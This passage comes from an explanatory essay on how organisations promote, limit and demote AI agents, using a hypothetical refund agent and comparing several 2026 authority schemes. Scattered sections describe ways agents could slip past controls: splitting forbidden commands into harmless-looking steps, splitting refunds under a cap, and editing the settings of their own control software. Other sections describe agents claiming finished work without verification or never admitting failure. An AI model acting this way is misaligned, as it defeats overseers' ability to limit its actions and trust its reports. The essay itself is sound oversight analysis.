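where *n* is the number of cases, *m* is the size of each group, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same group. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 claims are worth 300/1.9, or about 158. Had all of them been clean, the upper bound would be 1.9% instead of 1.0%. With a correlation of 0.5 they would be worth only about 55.

Choosing claims at random from the whole quarter avoids most of this problem for that quarter. This is better than correcting for the correlation afterwards, because three errors are far too few to estimate it. The retailer should at least check whether the errors have a common cause.

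Correlation can also make a spotless record harder to interpret. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that additional tests without a failure can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence in the software. A plausible reason is that a very long run without failures starts to suggest that the tests are repeating one another. The paper finds that this doesn't happen if the software may be free of faults, as with a very simple safety system for a nuclear reactor. Nobody could reasonably assume that an agent that judges photographs of kettles might be free of faults.

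The risk of a wrong promotion also grows with the number of task classes. Taneja and Weber calculate that a company applying a 95% rule to 100 classes should expect about five wrong promotions and has a 99.4% chance of at least one. This is the worst case, in which the agent's error rate is exactly at the limit in every class. If its error rate is well below the limit in most classes, the company should expect fewer wrong promotions.

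The simplest correction divides the 5% risk by the number of classes. With 100 classes, each is allowed a 0.05% risk, so ruling out a 2% error rate takes 377 clean cases instead of 149. Bhardwaj uses the less demanding Holm correction, in which the class with the strongest evidence has to meet 0.05/100, the next strongest 0.05/99, and so on until one fails. Badithela and colleagues go further by passing on the risk allowance from each settled comparison to those still undecided. Correcting for every class seems excessive where errors do little harm and the retailer can quickly demote the agent, but it is sensible where a single wrong promotion could do serious damage.

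A low error rate per action can also add up to many errors over time. As Taneja and Weber note, an agent that fails on 0.5% of actions has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 unattended actions, and should fail five times on average. For small refunds, five failures may be acceptable. If the retailer wanted no more than a 5% chance of any failure in 1,000 actions, the agent's error rate could be no higher than about 0.005%, and ruling out a higher rate would take about 58,400 cases without a failure.

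### Rare and severe harm

The required number of cases becomes impractical when the harm is rare but severe. Suppose the refund agent could send one customer's bank details to another, and the retailer would tolerate this no more than once in 100,000 claims. The retailer would need about 300,000 clean claims, or 75 years' worth, to rule out a higher rate.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes the same calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States were involved in crashes that killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

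That figure assumes perfect performance during the test. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, a developer would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. If the rate were only 5% lower, the developer would need 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one, or two months of driving, would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries. Likewise, an agent's record can be long enough to measure its frequent small errors reliably and still provide almost no information about its worst ones.

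Engineers had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software much earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered how far a period without failures predicts the next one. For an observer with no prior beliefs about the failure rate, the chance that a system survives a further time *t* after running without failure for a time *t₀* is

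*t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

If *t* equals *t₀*, the chance is one half. Aviation rules required some systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This observer would need to see a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failure before giving the system even a 50% chance of running another billion without one.

If we count claims instead of hours, an agent that has handled 1,000 refunds without a severe error has a 50% chance of handling the next 1,000 without one, and a 10% chance of handling the next 9,000. A manager with good reasons to trust the agent could start from a more favourable belief. But Littlewood and Strigini show that when the goal is far beyond the length of the test, the observer has to believe in the system's reliability almost as strongly before the test as after it, so the manager would have to justify that belief with something other than the count.

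### Evidence other than counting

A test can focus on the situations where an agent is most likely to fail. Suppose one refund claim in 1,000 includes a copied photograph. The retailer can prepare 59 test claims with copied photographs, and if the agent detects them all, the retailer can rule out a 5% miss rate on such claims. Such claims are 0.1% of the total, so missed copies would cause errors in less than 0.005% of all claims. Showing this with ordinary claims would take about 60,000 claims handled without an error. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly estimates a separate failure probability for each situation that a safety-related machine-learning component may meet.

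This shortcut depends on knowing how common copied photographs are and making the test versions as hard to detect as real ones. It also covers only problems someone has thought of. Littlewood and Strigini consider software stress tests better for finding faults than for measuring reliability. An engineer can overload a bridge and infer that it will carry a normal load, but software has no comparable scale of difficulty.

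Simulations have a related limitation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that trades successfully with pretend money. Its results may show that its strategy is sound and that it stays within simulated limits, but they can't fully show how it would cope when its own trades move the market or a real order is only partly filled. The paper suggests that a promotion policy might also require stress tests, evidence from several sources and a minimum period of observation. The minimum period is useful because a large sample can still cover too short a time, as when a busy retailer collects 300 claims in a week when nothing unusual happens.

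A second safeguard may offer more protection than a longer record. If the agent and a separate check each missed 1% of dangerous payments, and their mistakes were independent, only 0.01% would get past both. Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming independence. In the experiments they cite, combining versions of a program written by separate teams improved reliability much less than independence would have implied. Some inputs are harder for every version. Similarly, two AI models looking at the same blurred photograph may both misread it. A $50 cap in the payment system is more dependable because it doesn't have to interpret the photograph and engineers can test it thoroughly.

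A supplier's past success is limited evidence that its next agent will be reliable. Suppose a software team has built ten agents and all ten have proved reliable. For an observer with no other information, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance that the next one will be reliable at 11/12, or about 92%. This figure assumes that the new agent resembles the old ones, and they note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

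Conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies to self-driving cars, can combine such evidence with the record. The assessor needs to state only part of a prior belief. For example, the refund manager might be 80% confident, from tests and experience with similar agents, that the error rate is below 0.1%. The calculation then makes the least favourable assumptions consistent with that belief. After 82 clean claims, the manager could be 95% confident that the error rate was no higher than 2%. Without any prior belief, this would take 149 clean claims. The saving depends on the 80% confidence being justified, however, and it wouldn't make a test of 275 million miles practical. Littlewood and Strigini likewise found that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically.

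An organisation can also limit its risk while it gathers evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes an approach to self-driving cars called confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer expands use in stages and treats safe operation in each stage as evidence for moving to the next. Short stages help because, under the formula for surviving a further period, an agent that has handled 1,000 refunds without a severe error has only a 50% chance of handling another 1,000 without one, but a 95% chance of handling another 50.

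Dividing the next 1,000 refunds into stages doesn't change the overall 50% chance, but it lets the retailer check for severe errors between stages, before many more claims depend on the agent. The retailer has to leave time between stages for late errors to emerge, or it will start the next stage without knowing how the last one went.

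## Rules for extending and withdrawing authority

To promote an agent, an organisation needs both a low enough upper bound on the agent's error rate and a rule that specifies which evidence counts, who decides, which actions the promotion covers and what ends it. Five proposals from 2026 contain such rules. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja promote an agent one skill at a time as its correction rate falls. In the Open Agent Trust System, Taneja and Weber count consecutive approvals. In *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, Sato calculates five scores from an agent's activity records. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S set out the evidence a coding agent needs at each autonomy level. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes software that recalculates an agent's authority whenever the evidence for it changes.

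| Scheme | Evidence | Who promotes | Scope | How authority falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Apprentice (Weber and Taneja) | Correction rate; optional quality score | A person, once the agent meets the conditions | One skill | Automatically, if corrections or uncertainty rise too far |
| Open Agent Trust System (Taneja and Weber) | Consecutive human approvals | Software, by counting | One class of action on one resource | A rejection resets the count; no rule for a class already promoted |
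| Progressive Trust (Sato) | Five scores from system records | A person, on the software's recommendation | The whole agent by default | A person approves all but the least urgent reductions |
| Soei (Khan and Kumar K S) | Independent checks on finished work | Separate policy software, not yet built | One class of task | Automatically, if results worsen |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* | Any evidence that is valid and fits current conditions | Software, below a ceiling that a person sets | Any mix of action, resource, value and time | Automatically, if the evidence stops applying |

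Some of these researchers have a commercial interest. Taneja and Weber, who wrote *The Digital Apprentice* at Pheo, state that the company sells the Open Agent Trust System. Sato gives his company as MyAuberge in his draft but doesn't state whether it sells the system. Khan and Kumar K S work at Intel and describe a research prototype. Mehdi Shajari lists himself as an independent researcher on his continuous-authorisation paper and gives an email address at totaltrust.ai.

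Sato's proposal is an individual's Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit such a working document to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. Version 03 is dated 5 September 2026 and expires in March 2027.

### Promotion by correction rate

The Digital Apprentice has four tiers. In the first, the agent observes people at work and produces nothing. After a set number of sessions, a person can move it to the second, a sandbox where it writes drafts and a supervisor reviews every one. In the third, its outputs take effect once a person approves them. In the fourth, it acts alone under monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions. The refund manager is considering the move into this tier.

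To test whether an agent is ready, the software divides its record into separate windows, each with the same number of outputs. If *ρₜ* is the share of outputs in window *t* that reviewers corrected, every promotion after the first requires

*ρₜ < ρₜ₋₃* and *ρₜ ≤ τ*

where *τ* is a ceiling on the correction rate. The agent must therefore have improved since three windows earlier and must now need few corrections. If the organisation has a validated way to score quality, a set share of the outputs must also reach a minimum score. A person then has to authorise the promotion, and the system records who did so. Weber and Taneja suggest no window size or ceiling.

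An agent that reviewers never correct can't meet the first condition. Its correction rate is zero in every window and can't fall, so it would stay in the sandbox forever. Good agents that make occasional mistakes are also at a disadvantage. With windows of 100 outputs, an agent with a steady correction rate of 3% has a 42% chance of showing an improvement at any one check. The chance falls to 35% at a steady 1% and to 27% at 0.5%, because the two windows are more likely to contain the same number of corrections. An agent that has just recovered from a bad spell passes easily. Requiring only that the rate hasn't risen would remove most of this problem.

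The rule can also promote an agent because its reviewers have become careless. Suppose an agent's error rate stays at 6%, but clerks who used to catch half of its errors now catch a quarter. The correction rate falls from 3% to 1.5%, which meets both conditions if the ceiling is 2%. Weber and Taneja recognise the danger and recommend periodic seeded checks, but their formula doesn't include the results of those checks. An organisation could also require the latest measured catch rate to be above a minimum.

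Their pilot didn't test promotion or demotion. They used between 40 and 60 prompts in each condition, and had one AI model write the answers and another grade them on six qualities, such as whether the advice was practical. The average grade was 0.717 when the first model could only look up source documents, and 0.957 after the researchers had turned the documents into guidance on an expert's method and style. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the average fell to 0.930, and a different way of combining candidate answers brought it back to 0.957. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the answers were graded before any person had checked them. The pilot offers some evidence that automated grades can reveal a change of topic, but none that the promotion conditions select reliable agents.

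### The refund agent under two rules

The Open Agent Trust System counts consecutive approvals and does not take improvement into account. Taneja and Weber propose requiring 149 consecutive approvals for a 2% error limit, but their shipped software requires only ten. The hypothetical refund agent shows how much this rule can differ from the Digital Apprentice's.

Suppose the correction ceiling is 2%. The agent's original 1,000 recommendations, split into ten windows of 100, had 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 corrections, and the longest run without a correction was 90 cases. The retailer then changed the configuration. Clerks accepted all of the first 400 recommendations from the new configuration, including the three that an adjudicator later found wrong in an audit of 300.

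| Configuration | Digital Apprentice | 149 approvals in a row | Evidence from adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Eligible: 1% in the last window, 3% three windows earlier | Not promoted | About 6% wrong, so not ready |
| New | Never eligible while clerks make no corrections | Promoted at case 149 | 1% wrong, with an upper bound of 2.6%, so inconclusive |

The two rules lead to opposite decisions on both configurations. The Digital Apprentice's rule would let the manager promote the original configuration, which is worse, because its corrections had fallen, and would block the better new one. The counting rule correctly blocks the original configuration, but it promotes the new one before the evidence supports a 2% limit. With the shipped threshold of ten, it would also have promoted the original configuration within its first 100 claims, because five corrections can't split 95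 approvals into runs that are all shorter than ten.

Both rules use the clerks' decisions as evidence, so neither can respond to errors that the clerks miss. The manager could keep the structure of either rule but apply it to adjudicated outcomes. This would take more work, but a run of 149 correct recommendations would then provide some evidence of the agent's accuracy.

### Scores from system records

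Sato relies much less on reviewers. In his design, an enforcement component checks each proposed action against a written policy, permits or denies it, and signs a record that the agent can't edit. Software calculates five scores between 0 and 1 from these records. A new agent starts at 0.5 on each.

| Score | What raises it | Weight | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | High stated confidence in actions that the policy permits | 30% | 60 days |
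| Judgement | Asking for help when a person agrees that it was needed | 25% | 45 days |
| Effectiveness | Sessions that reach their declared goal | 20% | 30 days |
| Precision | Few actions taken to undo earlier ones | 15% | 30 days |
| Adaptability | A successful new attempt after a denial | 10% | 45 days |

The weights produce an overall score for people to read, but Sato forbids operators from changing authority automatically based on that score alone. The software recommends a promotion when all five scores reach their thresholds, each is based on at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and the last 30 days contain no strongly negative event. Even if the sessions were independent, 20 without an error would leave an upper bound of about 14% on the error rate.

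Sato's self-assessment score measures whether the agent's confidence matches the policy engine's decisions, although Sato describes it as whether the agent knows what it doesn't know. For the kettle claim, a policy engine could check that $34 was below the $50 limit and that the customer had claimed within 30 days. It would permit the payment, and the agent's 92% confidence would count as strongly positive. Discovering on day 58 that the photograph was copied wouldn't change that. The Brier score uses the real outcome, so the same discovery turned one of the agent's best entries into one of its worst.

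The other scores probably wouldn't reflect the error either. The session reached its goal of settling the claim, and precision would fall only if the agent's records showed an action to undo the payment. Measuring agreement with policy is still useful, because an agent that is often confident about forbidden actions shouldn't receive more authority. But a retailer's agent could regularly pay false claims and still get excellent scores.

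A different problem is that the judgement score can penalise an agent for what people do. If a person approves an escalated case in under 30 seconds, the software treats the case as trivial and lowers the score, although the person may have been careless. If the agent urgently needs a decision and nobody answers, that counts as strongly negative and blocks promotion for 30 days. An agent that repeatedly records its uncertainty without asking for help receives only a mild penalty. Developers who tune an agent to earn promotion would therefore have a reason to make it ask less often.

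The draft's worked example also suggests that the formulas need testing. In the example, an agent takes 47 steps, one of them to undo an earlier action, a rate of 2.1%. The precision formula divides that rate by 5% and subtracts the result from one, which gives 0.57, but the example gives the agent a precision score of 0.90. Sato describes the example's values as illustrative.

Khan and Kumar K S use evidence that is closer to an outcome. When a coding agent reports that it has finished, they look for an independent check after its last edit, such as a test or a run of the program. From 45 sessions by one developer using one coding product, they estimate that 23% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without such a check (95% interval: 17% to 36%). Of the 322 to-do items the agent marked complete after making edits, 186 (58%) had no check between the edit and the claim.

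Their levels require progressively stronger evidence:

- To edit files with a person's approval, an agent needs a record that separates edits it requested from edits that succeeded.
- To hand back work without approval at each step, it must have a check behind every claim of completion or flag the claim as unverified, and its records must contain no leaked passwords or keys.
- To run several sessions that build on one another, at least 95% of its completion claims must have a check behind them. In the sessions studied, the figure was 42%.
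- To merge and deploy code unattended, it also needs results from tests with known answers, a signed record of where each file came from, and a system that revokes its authority if results worsen.

Intel's prototype can't yet apply most of these requirements. It detects that a test ran but not whether the test passed, so a failed test counts as proof. Khan and Kumar K S also say that a check doesn't prove the code is correct. The retailer could similarly require evidence that the refund agent opened the photograph and the delivery scan before each recommendation. This would expose an agent that skips steps, although an agent can open both and still misjudge the claim.

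### Who approves a promotion

Weber and Taneja require a person to authorise every promotion. Sato does too, and doesn't let operators switch this requirement off. Each promotion then has a named owner, who can consider facts missing from the record, such as a planned change to the refund policy. As with reviewing refunds, the weakness is that a manager who receives a favourable recommendation for each of fifty task classes may start to approve them all.

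Sato's requirement covers changes to an agent's overall ceiling, but not access granted through policies that refer directly to the scores. In one of the draft's examples, an agent whose credential allows it to read health data gets access once its self-assessment score reaches 0.75 and its judgement score reaches 0.70. A person wrote the policy, but nobody approves the access when it begins. The retailer could produce the same effect with a policy that waives clerk approval above a certain score.

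*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* explicitly adopts this arrangement. A person sets the agent's maximum authority, and software calculates how much of it the current evidence supports. Each piece of evidence must be genuine, up to date, and applicable to current conditions. For example, the manager might set a ceiling of $50 per claim, and the software might reduce the agent's limit to $20 when a photograph-checking service failed, then restore it to $50 when the service returned. The paper identifies *Earned Authority*, by Zhang and Zhang, as the most closely related work. That scheme also fixes a ceiling, lets authority shrink freely below it, and requires specified evidence before authority expands.

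Restoring authority automatically makes sense after a brief fault with a known cause. It is harder to justify for a first promotion, because a mistake in the evidence or the rules would give the agent new powers without anyone noticing. Shajari tested a trading version with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker. The tests showed that the software reduced and restored authority as designed, but they can't show that the resulting level of authority was right.

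### Narrow scope and classes that never qualify

Combining different tasks in one record can hide an agent's serious weakness at one of them. Suppose an agent handles 950 simple claims with an error rate of 0.5% and 50 electronics claims with an error rate of 20%. Its overall error rate is about 1.5%, which is below the manager's 2% limit.

The Open Agent Trust System prevents this by keeping a separate record for each class of action on each resource. An agent might be free to write documentation in one code repository but never allowed to read a password file. Sato's scores combine everything an agent does, though he recommends separate records where the types of work differ. However, each separate record grows slowly. At 50 electronics claims a quarter, the retailer would need nine months to collect 149 cases. Taneja and Weber considered combining evidence for the same class across resources,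 which would reduce the number of approvals, but preferred to keep the records separate.

Their system never promotes 13 of its 33 classes, however long the record. It gives each class a severity rank and excludes every class ranked 75 or higher. The excluded classes include deleting a repository, reading credentials, running code from the internet, deploying software and changing who has access to a system. They argue that a clean record can't make an irreversible action reversible.

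In their sandbox test, they told an agent to install software add-ons that security scanners had rated clean but whose instructions included an action in one of these classes. The agent issued commands for 53 add-ons and attempted such an action for 23 of them. The system stopped it every time. Most interruptions could also have been avoided without lifting the exclusions. Of the 170 interruptions, 145 were for ordinary shell commands, so an operator who promoted that class would have seen only 25, or about one for every two add-ons.

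A permanent exclusion works only if the software detects the excluded action. The system classifies one command at a time, and Taneja and Weber found that it missed all three test cases in which they split a download and its execution into separate commands. Once an operator promotes ordinary shell commands, an agent could run code from the internet in steps that each look harmless. The retailer's $50 limit has a similar problem, since an agent could split a $120 refund into three payments of $40. Limiting the total refunded per order, as well as each payment, would prevent this.

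Exclusions can also be too broad. Taneja and Weber counted deleting a build folder as destructive, although a developer can recreate it in minutes. If the retailer excluded every irreversible payment, clerks would always have to approve $34 refunds. Exclusions should depend on the largest possible loss as well as on whether the company can undo the action. A wrong $34 refund may be unrecoverable, but the retailer loses only $34. Sending a customer's bank details to a stranger is also irreversible and could cost the customer far more, so it is a much better candidate for permanent exclusion.

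### Staged limits

Value limits let an organisation give an agent more authority while limiting the loss if that decision proves wrong. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* treats authority as a set of separate limits on actions, resources, value, autonomy, time and other conditions, so an organisation can tighten one without changing the others. For example, a trading agent might lose permission to place orders but continue to analyse the market.

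The refund manager could use three invented stages. Clerks would continue to decide every refusal at each stage.

| Stage | Largest unattended payment | Daily total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $100 |
| 2 | $35 | $200 |
| 3 | $50 | $400 |

If the agent started paying every false claim during stage 1 and nobody noticed for two weeks, the retailer would lose at most $1,400. The manager can calculate that figure without knowing the agent's error rate, so the limits are especially useful at the start, when the evidence is weakest.

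A value limit doesn't protect customers whose claims the agent wrongly refuses, because a refusal costs the retailer no money. The original configuration got about 13% of its refusals wrong, so the manager has good reason to leave refusals with the clerks until the new configuration has its own audited record on refusals.

Success at one stage is incomplete evidence of success at the next. Customers who submit false claims have more to gain from a $50 refund than from a $10 one, so the agent may meet more fraud as its limit rises. The retailer can prepare by having the agent keep making recommendations on larger claims while clerks decide them, so that by the end of stage 1 the ledger already contains recommendations on claims between $20 and $35.

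### Withdrawing authority

Demotion should generally need less evidence than promotion, because an unnecessary demotion adds little work. At 40 seconds each, a clerk can review 100 refund claims in a little over an hour. In the Digital Apprentice, software automatically demotes an agent when its correction rate passes a set level or its inputs differ too much from those it has seen before. To regain its autonomy, the agent must meet all the promotion conditions again and receive a new authorisation.

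Under the rules in Sato's draft, an agent can lose authority more slowly after a serious event than after a minor one. Operators may let the software apply a reduction automatically only if it is classed as advisory, the lowest of three levels of urgency. A strongly negative event produces a recommendation at the highest level, which always needs a person's approval. The agent could therefore keep its authority over a weekend while the recommendation waits for approval. The draft's introduction contradicts this by allowing automatic reductions after strongly negative events, which seems the better rule.

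Taneja and Weber give no rule for withdrawing authority from a class of actions once their system has promoted it. During the trial period a rejection resets the count, but after promotion nobody reviews the actions, so there are no rejections. The Digital Apprentice has a milder form of this problem, because its correction rate depends on people finding mistakes, and in the top tier they look only at exceptions. A promoted agent could appear to improve because people were checking less of its work.

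The retailer can avoid this by auditing a random share of unattended claims and demoting the agent when the errors found reach a set threshold. The table compares two thresholds, applied to windows of 100 audited claims, for an agent that is normally wrong 1% of the time but might get worse.

| Demote after | Chance of demoting the 1% agent in 40 windows | Average number of windows to demote an agent that has worsened to 5% |
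|---|---|---|
| 4 or more errors in 100 | 52% | 1.3 |
| 6 or more errors in 100 | 2% | 2.6 |

If the retailer audited every claim, 40 windows would take a year. The stricter threshold would then have about an even chance of demoting the agent unnecessarily that year, but it would detect a worsened agent after about 135 claims, or 12 days. With a 10% audit, auditing the same number of claims would take four months. By then the agent would have settled about 1,350 claims, about 67 of them incorrectly.

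An error rate is therefore too slow to be the only trigger for withdrawing authority. Some single events should end unattended operation at once, such as a payment to the wrong card, a payment above the limit or access to another customer's records. The retailer can detect most of these from system logs without waiting for an adjudicator.

Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes of a rise in corrections and recommend a different response to each. If the expert's own method has changed, the agent needs new examples. If the agent has deteriorated, the organisation should return to an earlier version and review more of its work. If the standard for judging has changed, staff should revise the standard and rescore the old record. Automatic demotion is still reasonable while someone finds out which has happened, because all three leave the agent working to the wrong standard.

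Demotion also has to apply to actions that have been approved but haven't yet taken effect. Suppose the refund agent approves a payment on Friday evening, the payment system holds it until Monday, and the manager demotes the agent on Saturday. If the payment system checks permission only when the agent submits a payment, the money will still go out. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* solves this by assigning a new number each time an agent's authority changes. An order approved under number 41 carries that number, and the system rejects it if the current number is 42 when the order is due to take effect. The agent can then request approval again under its new limits. Shajari's prototype rejected out-of-date orders before they reached a simulated broker, but he didn't test the method across separate companies' systems.

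None of this works if the agent can remove the control. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that an agent able to run commands on the same computer could edit the settings that install their software. Their signed ledger would reveal changes to past entries, but it wouldn't stop the agent from disabling future checks. The retailer should therefore put the limits in the payment system, under an account the agent can't use.

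### Decay and expiry

Sato also reduces an agent's scores when it is idle, to stop an old record from justifying new authority indefinitely. Each score moves towards the baseline of 0.5 and must cover at least half of the remaining distance in each half-life. The simplest formula that meets this requirement is

*s(t) = b + (s₀ − b) × 2^(−t/H)*

where *s₀* is the score at the last new evidence, *b* is the baseline, *t* is the number of days since then and *H* is the half-life. A judgement score of 0.88 with a half-life of 45 days would fall to 0.69 after 45 days.

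The draft's requirements conflict for scores below the baseline. One clause prohibits a score from increasing without new evidence, while another requires a score below the baseline to rise towards it. With a baseline of 0.50 and a half-life of 30 days, the second clause would raise a precision score of 0.30 to 0.40 after a month and 0.45 after two, even if the agent had done nothing. The first clause is safer, because an agent with a poor record shouldn't be able to raise its score by waiting.

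Decay may also have no effect on what an agent is allowed to do. In Sato's example, an agent idle for 45 days keeps its full authority because all its scores are still above 0.5. Decay can never take a score below 0.5, so if an operator sets the threshold for reducing authority at or below that level, the agent will keep its authority however long it is idle. The draft does require the software to show any large decay to a person before they issue a new credential with a higher ceiling.

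An expiry date is simpler and applies to the permission itself. The continuous-authorisation paper includes a time limit in its description of authority, while neither of Pheo's schemes gives a promotion an end date. If the refund agent's promotion lasted three months, the agent would then need clerk approval again unless the manager renewed the promotion. Expiry doesn't depend on anyone detecting a fault, so it also protects against slow changes that audits miss and against managers who leave without handing over their responsibilities.

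The manager shouldn't demand the full original proof at every renewal, because even an agent that is wrong 1% of the time would usually fail another audit of 149 claims that allowed no errors. A renewal could instead require that a smaller audit shows no sign of deterioration, that there have been no serious incidents and that the configuration hasn't changed. The manager should complete the renewal before the expiry date, so that clerks don't suddenly have to review every claim, possibly during the busiest week of the year.

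## When a past record stops predicting

A manager who promotes an agent based on its record assumes that the future agent and its future cases will resemble the recorded ones. Suppose the audit of the invented refund agent's new configuration has grown from 300 claims to 505, and the agent got 5 of them wrong. The upper bound on its error rate is 2.1%, just above the manager's 2% limit. Then the supplier replaces the underlying model with a newer version, and the manager has to decide how much of the record still counts.

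### Discounting an old record

One option is to count each old case as a fraction of a case. Statisticians do this with the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power *w* between 0 and 1. As *From priors to performance* (2026) explains, a weight of 0 ignores the old data and a weight of 1 treats them as equal to new data. For an old record of *s* successes and *f* failures, starting from a uniform prior, the estimate of the success rate is

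*Beta(1 + ws, 1 + wf)*

With 500 successes, 5 failures and a weight of 0.2, this is Beta(101, 2). Successes are listed first here, unlike in the earlier Beta(4, 298). The 505 old claims now count as about 101, which *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) calls the effective sample size. The manager in effect used a weight of 0.05 earlier by counting the original configuration's 1,000 cases as 50.

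| Weight | Old claims counted | Estimate | Probability that the error rate is below 2% | New claims needed for 95%, if all are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 2% | 148 |
| 0.2 | 101 | Beta(101, 2) | 61% | 134 |
| 0.4 | 202 | Beta(201, 3) | 77% | 110 |
| 1 | 505 | Beta(501, 6) | 94% | 17 |

At a weight of 0.2, the old record shortens the retailer's audit by only 14 claims, or a little over two hours of an adjudicator's time, because the old errors count as well as the old successes. The saving becomes large only if the manager assumes that the two versions are nearly the same, which the audit is supposed to test.

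Discounting the old record also makes an estimate less certain without correcting it. If the new version got 5 of its first 50 claims wrong, those claims alone would give an average error-rate estimate of 11.5%. Adding the old record at a weight of 0.2 would lower that to 4.6%, so a bad new version would look less than half as error-prone.

The manager can't calculate the right weight for the old record without evidence about the new version. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter* finds that fully compatible old data deserve a weight of 1, but the manager doesn't yet know whether the data are compatible. *From priors to performance* describes methods that let the new data influence the weight, though a few dozen refund claims with one or two errors would provide little information about it. The size of the change is a rough guide to how much weight the old record deserves. *Trajectory-Aware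 Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) treats a change of model separately from a change of framework, the software around the model. It warns that a new framework can alter an agent's whole strategy, so old runs may no longer reflect its behaviour.

*ReSkill* (2026), a method for training agents, gives the old record less weight as new trials accumulate. The weight is *w = 1/(1 + n/M)*, where *n* is the number of new trials and *M* is a constant estimated from data. With few new trials the old record keeps almost all its weight, and with *M* of them it keeps half. This is sensible in training, where a noisy new estimate could waste effort. It would be dangerous as a promotion rule, because the old record would count most just after an upgrade, when nobody has seen the new version work. The refund manager would do better to start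 the new count at zero and use the old record only to decide whether the new version is worth auditing.

### Replaying old cases

The retailer can quickly test the new version on the 505 audited claims, whose correct answers it already knows. Refund recommendations suit this method because the claim, the order and the photograph existed before the agent read them. Suppose the new version corrects three of the five old errors but makes nine new ones. It would then have 11 of 505 wrong, or 2.2%, and the manager could reject it before it handled any new customer's claim.

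The replay needs the order as it stood on the day of the original decision. If the retailer kept only the order number, the new version may read a record that already shows the refund. The software team should also compare the decision and the amount, not the wording. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, has a mode that scores responses by text similarity, which would rate "pay $34" and "pay $84" as almost identical. *NovaFabric* doesn't guarantee exact replay of models that a supplier hosts, because such models can drift from month to month. The retailer could therefore replay a fixed sample every month, even if it has changed nothing itself.

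Replay works much less well when the agent's actions affect what it sees next. Suppose the new version asks a customer for a second photograph, which the old version never did. The ledger contains no reply to that request, so the replay can't continue without inventing one. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a "mock" replay gives a new model the recorded results of the old model's tool calls and checks whether it reaches the same verdict. This tests how the new model reasons about evidence the old one collected, but not what evidence the new model would have collected.

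*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this problem in coding agents by stopping runs 30% or 70% of the way through, restoring the files as they stood at that point, and letting either the same model or a different one continue. After an early switch of model, about three-quarters of runs took a different next action from the one recorded. When the same model continued, 35% of the smaller model's runs did so, and 6% of the larger model's. Only 3% of the later recorded states remained valid after an early switch to the larger model, and 8% after a switch to the smaller one. Replaying the record would therefore have tested nearly all the new model's later decisions in situations that did not arise when it actually ran.

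She also tested whether logs of each model's separate runs could predict the result of a switch. The logs predicted failure for all three switched runs that succeeded, and success for two that failed. Five cases are weak evidence, and both models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks. The finding about actions is stronger, since it doesn't depend on whether the agent finishes the task. But part of the gap is noise. The smaller model diverged from its own earlier run at least 90% of the time, even at a setting that is supposed to remove randomness.

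Recorded failures are still useful for testing a repair. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records every call an agent makes to a model or tool. A developer can then replay some of the recorded calls and run the others with new code. In one of the paper's six test incidents, a refund tool took the refund amount from the order number. The test sends the same faulty request to the repaired tool and checks that a cap on the amount blocks it. In all six incidents, the faulty code failed the test and the repaired code passed, but Chawla and Koul simulated the models and wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together.

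They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to see which ones the tests would detect. The tests caught 51, including every change that let the original unsafe action through. For 110 of the others, no test built from the same recordings could have caught the change, because each recording contains only one input. A retailer that turned every past error into such a test would know that old errors hadn't returned, but would learn little about the rate of new ones.

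The reliability of an agent's own reports may be the part of its record that carries over least well after an upgrade. *CURA* (2026) ran two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. When the stronger agent claimed to have finished a task, it was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the weaker one. Yet the weaker agent admitted failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did. A manager who relies on an agent to report its failures could therefore lose that warning after an upgrade, even if the agent's work improves. The manager would also need to recheck the agent's calibration.

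### Records and the pace of replacement

The retailer handles about 77 small claims a week. An audit needs nearly 1,000 claims to have an 80% chance of passing an agent that is wrong 1% of the time. Those claims would take 13 weeks to arrive, and waiting another 60 days for late errors to surface would bring the total to about five months.

New models appear much faster than that. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of language models' performance, changed 17 times after February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index, says that GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023 and that no model since has led for much more than three months.

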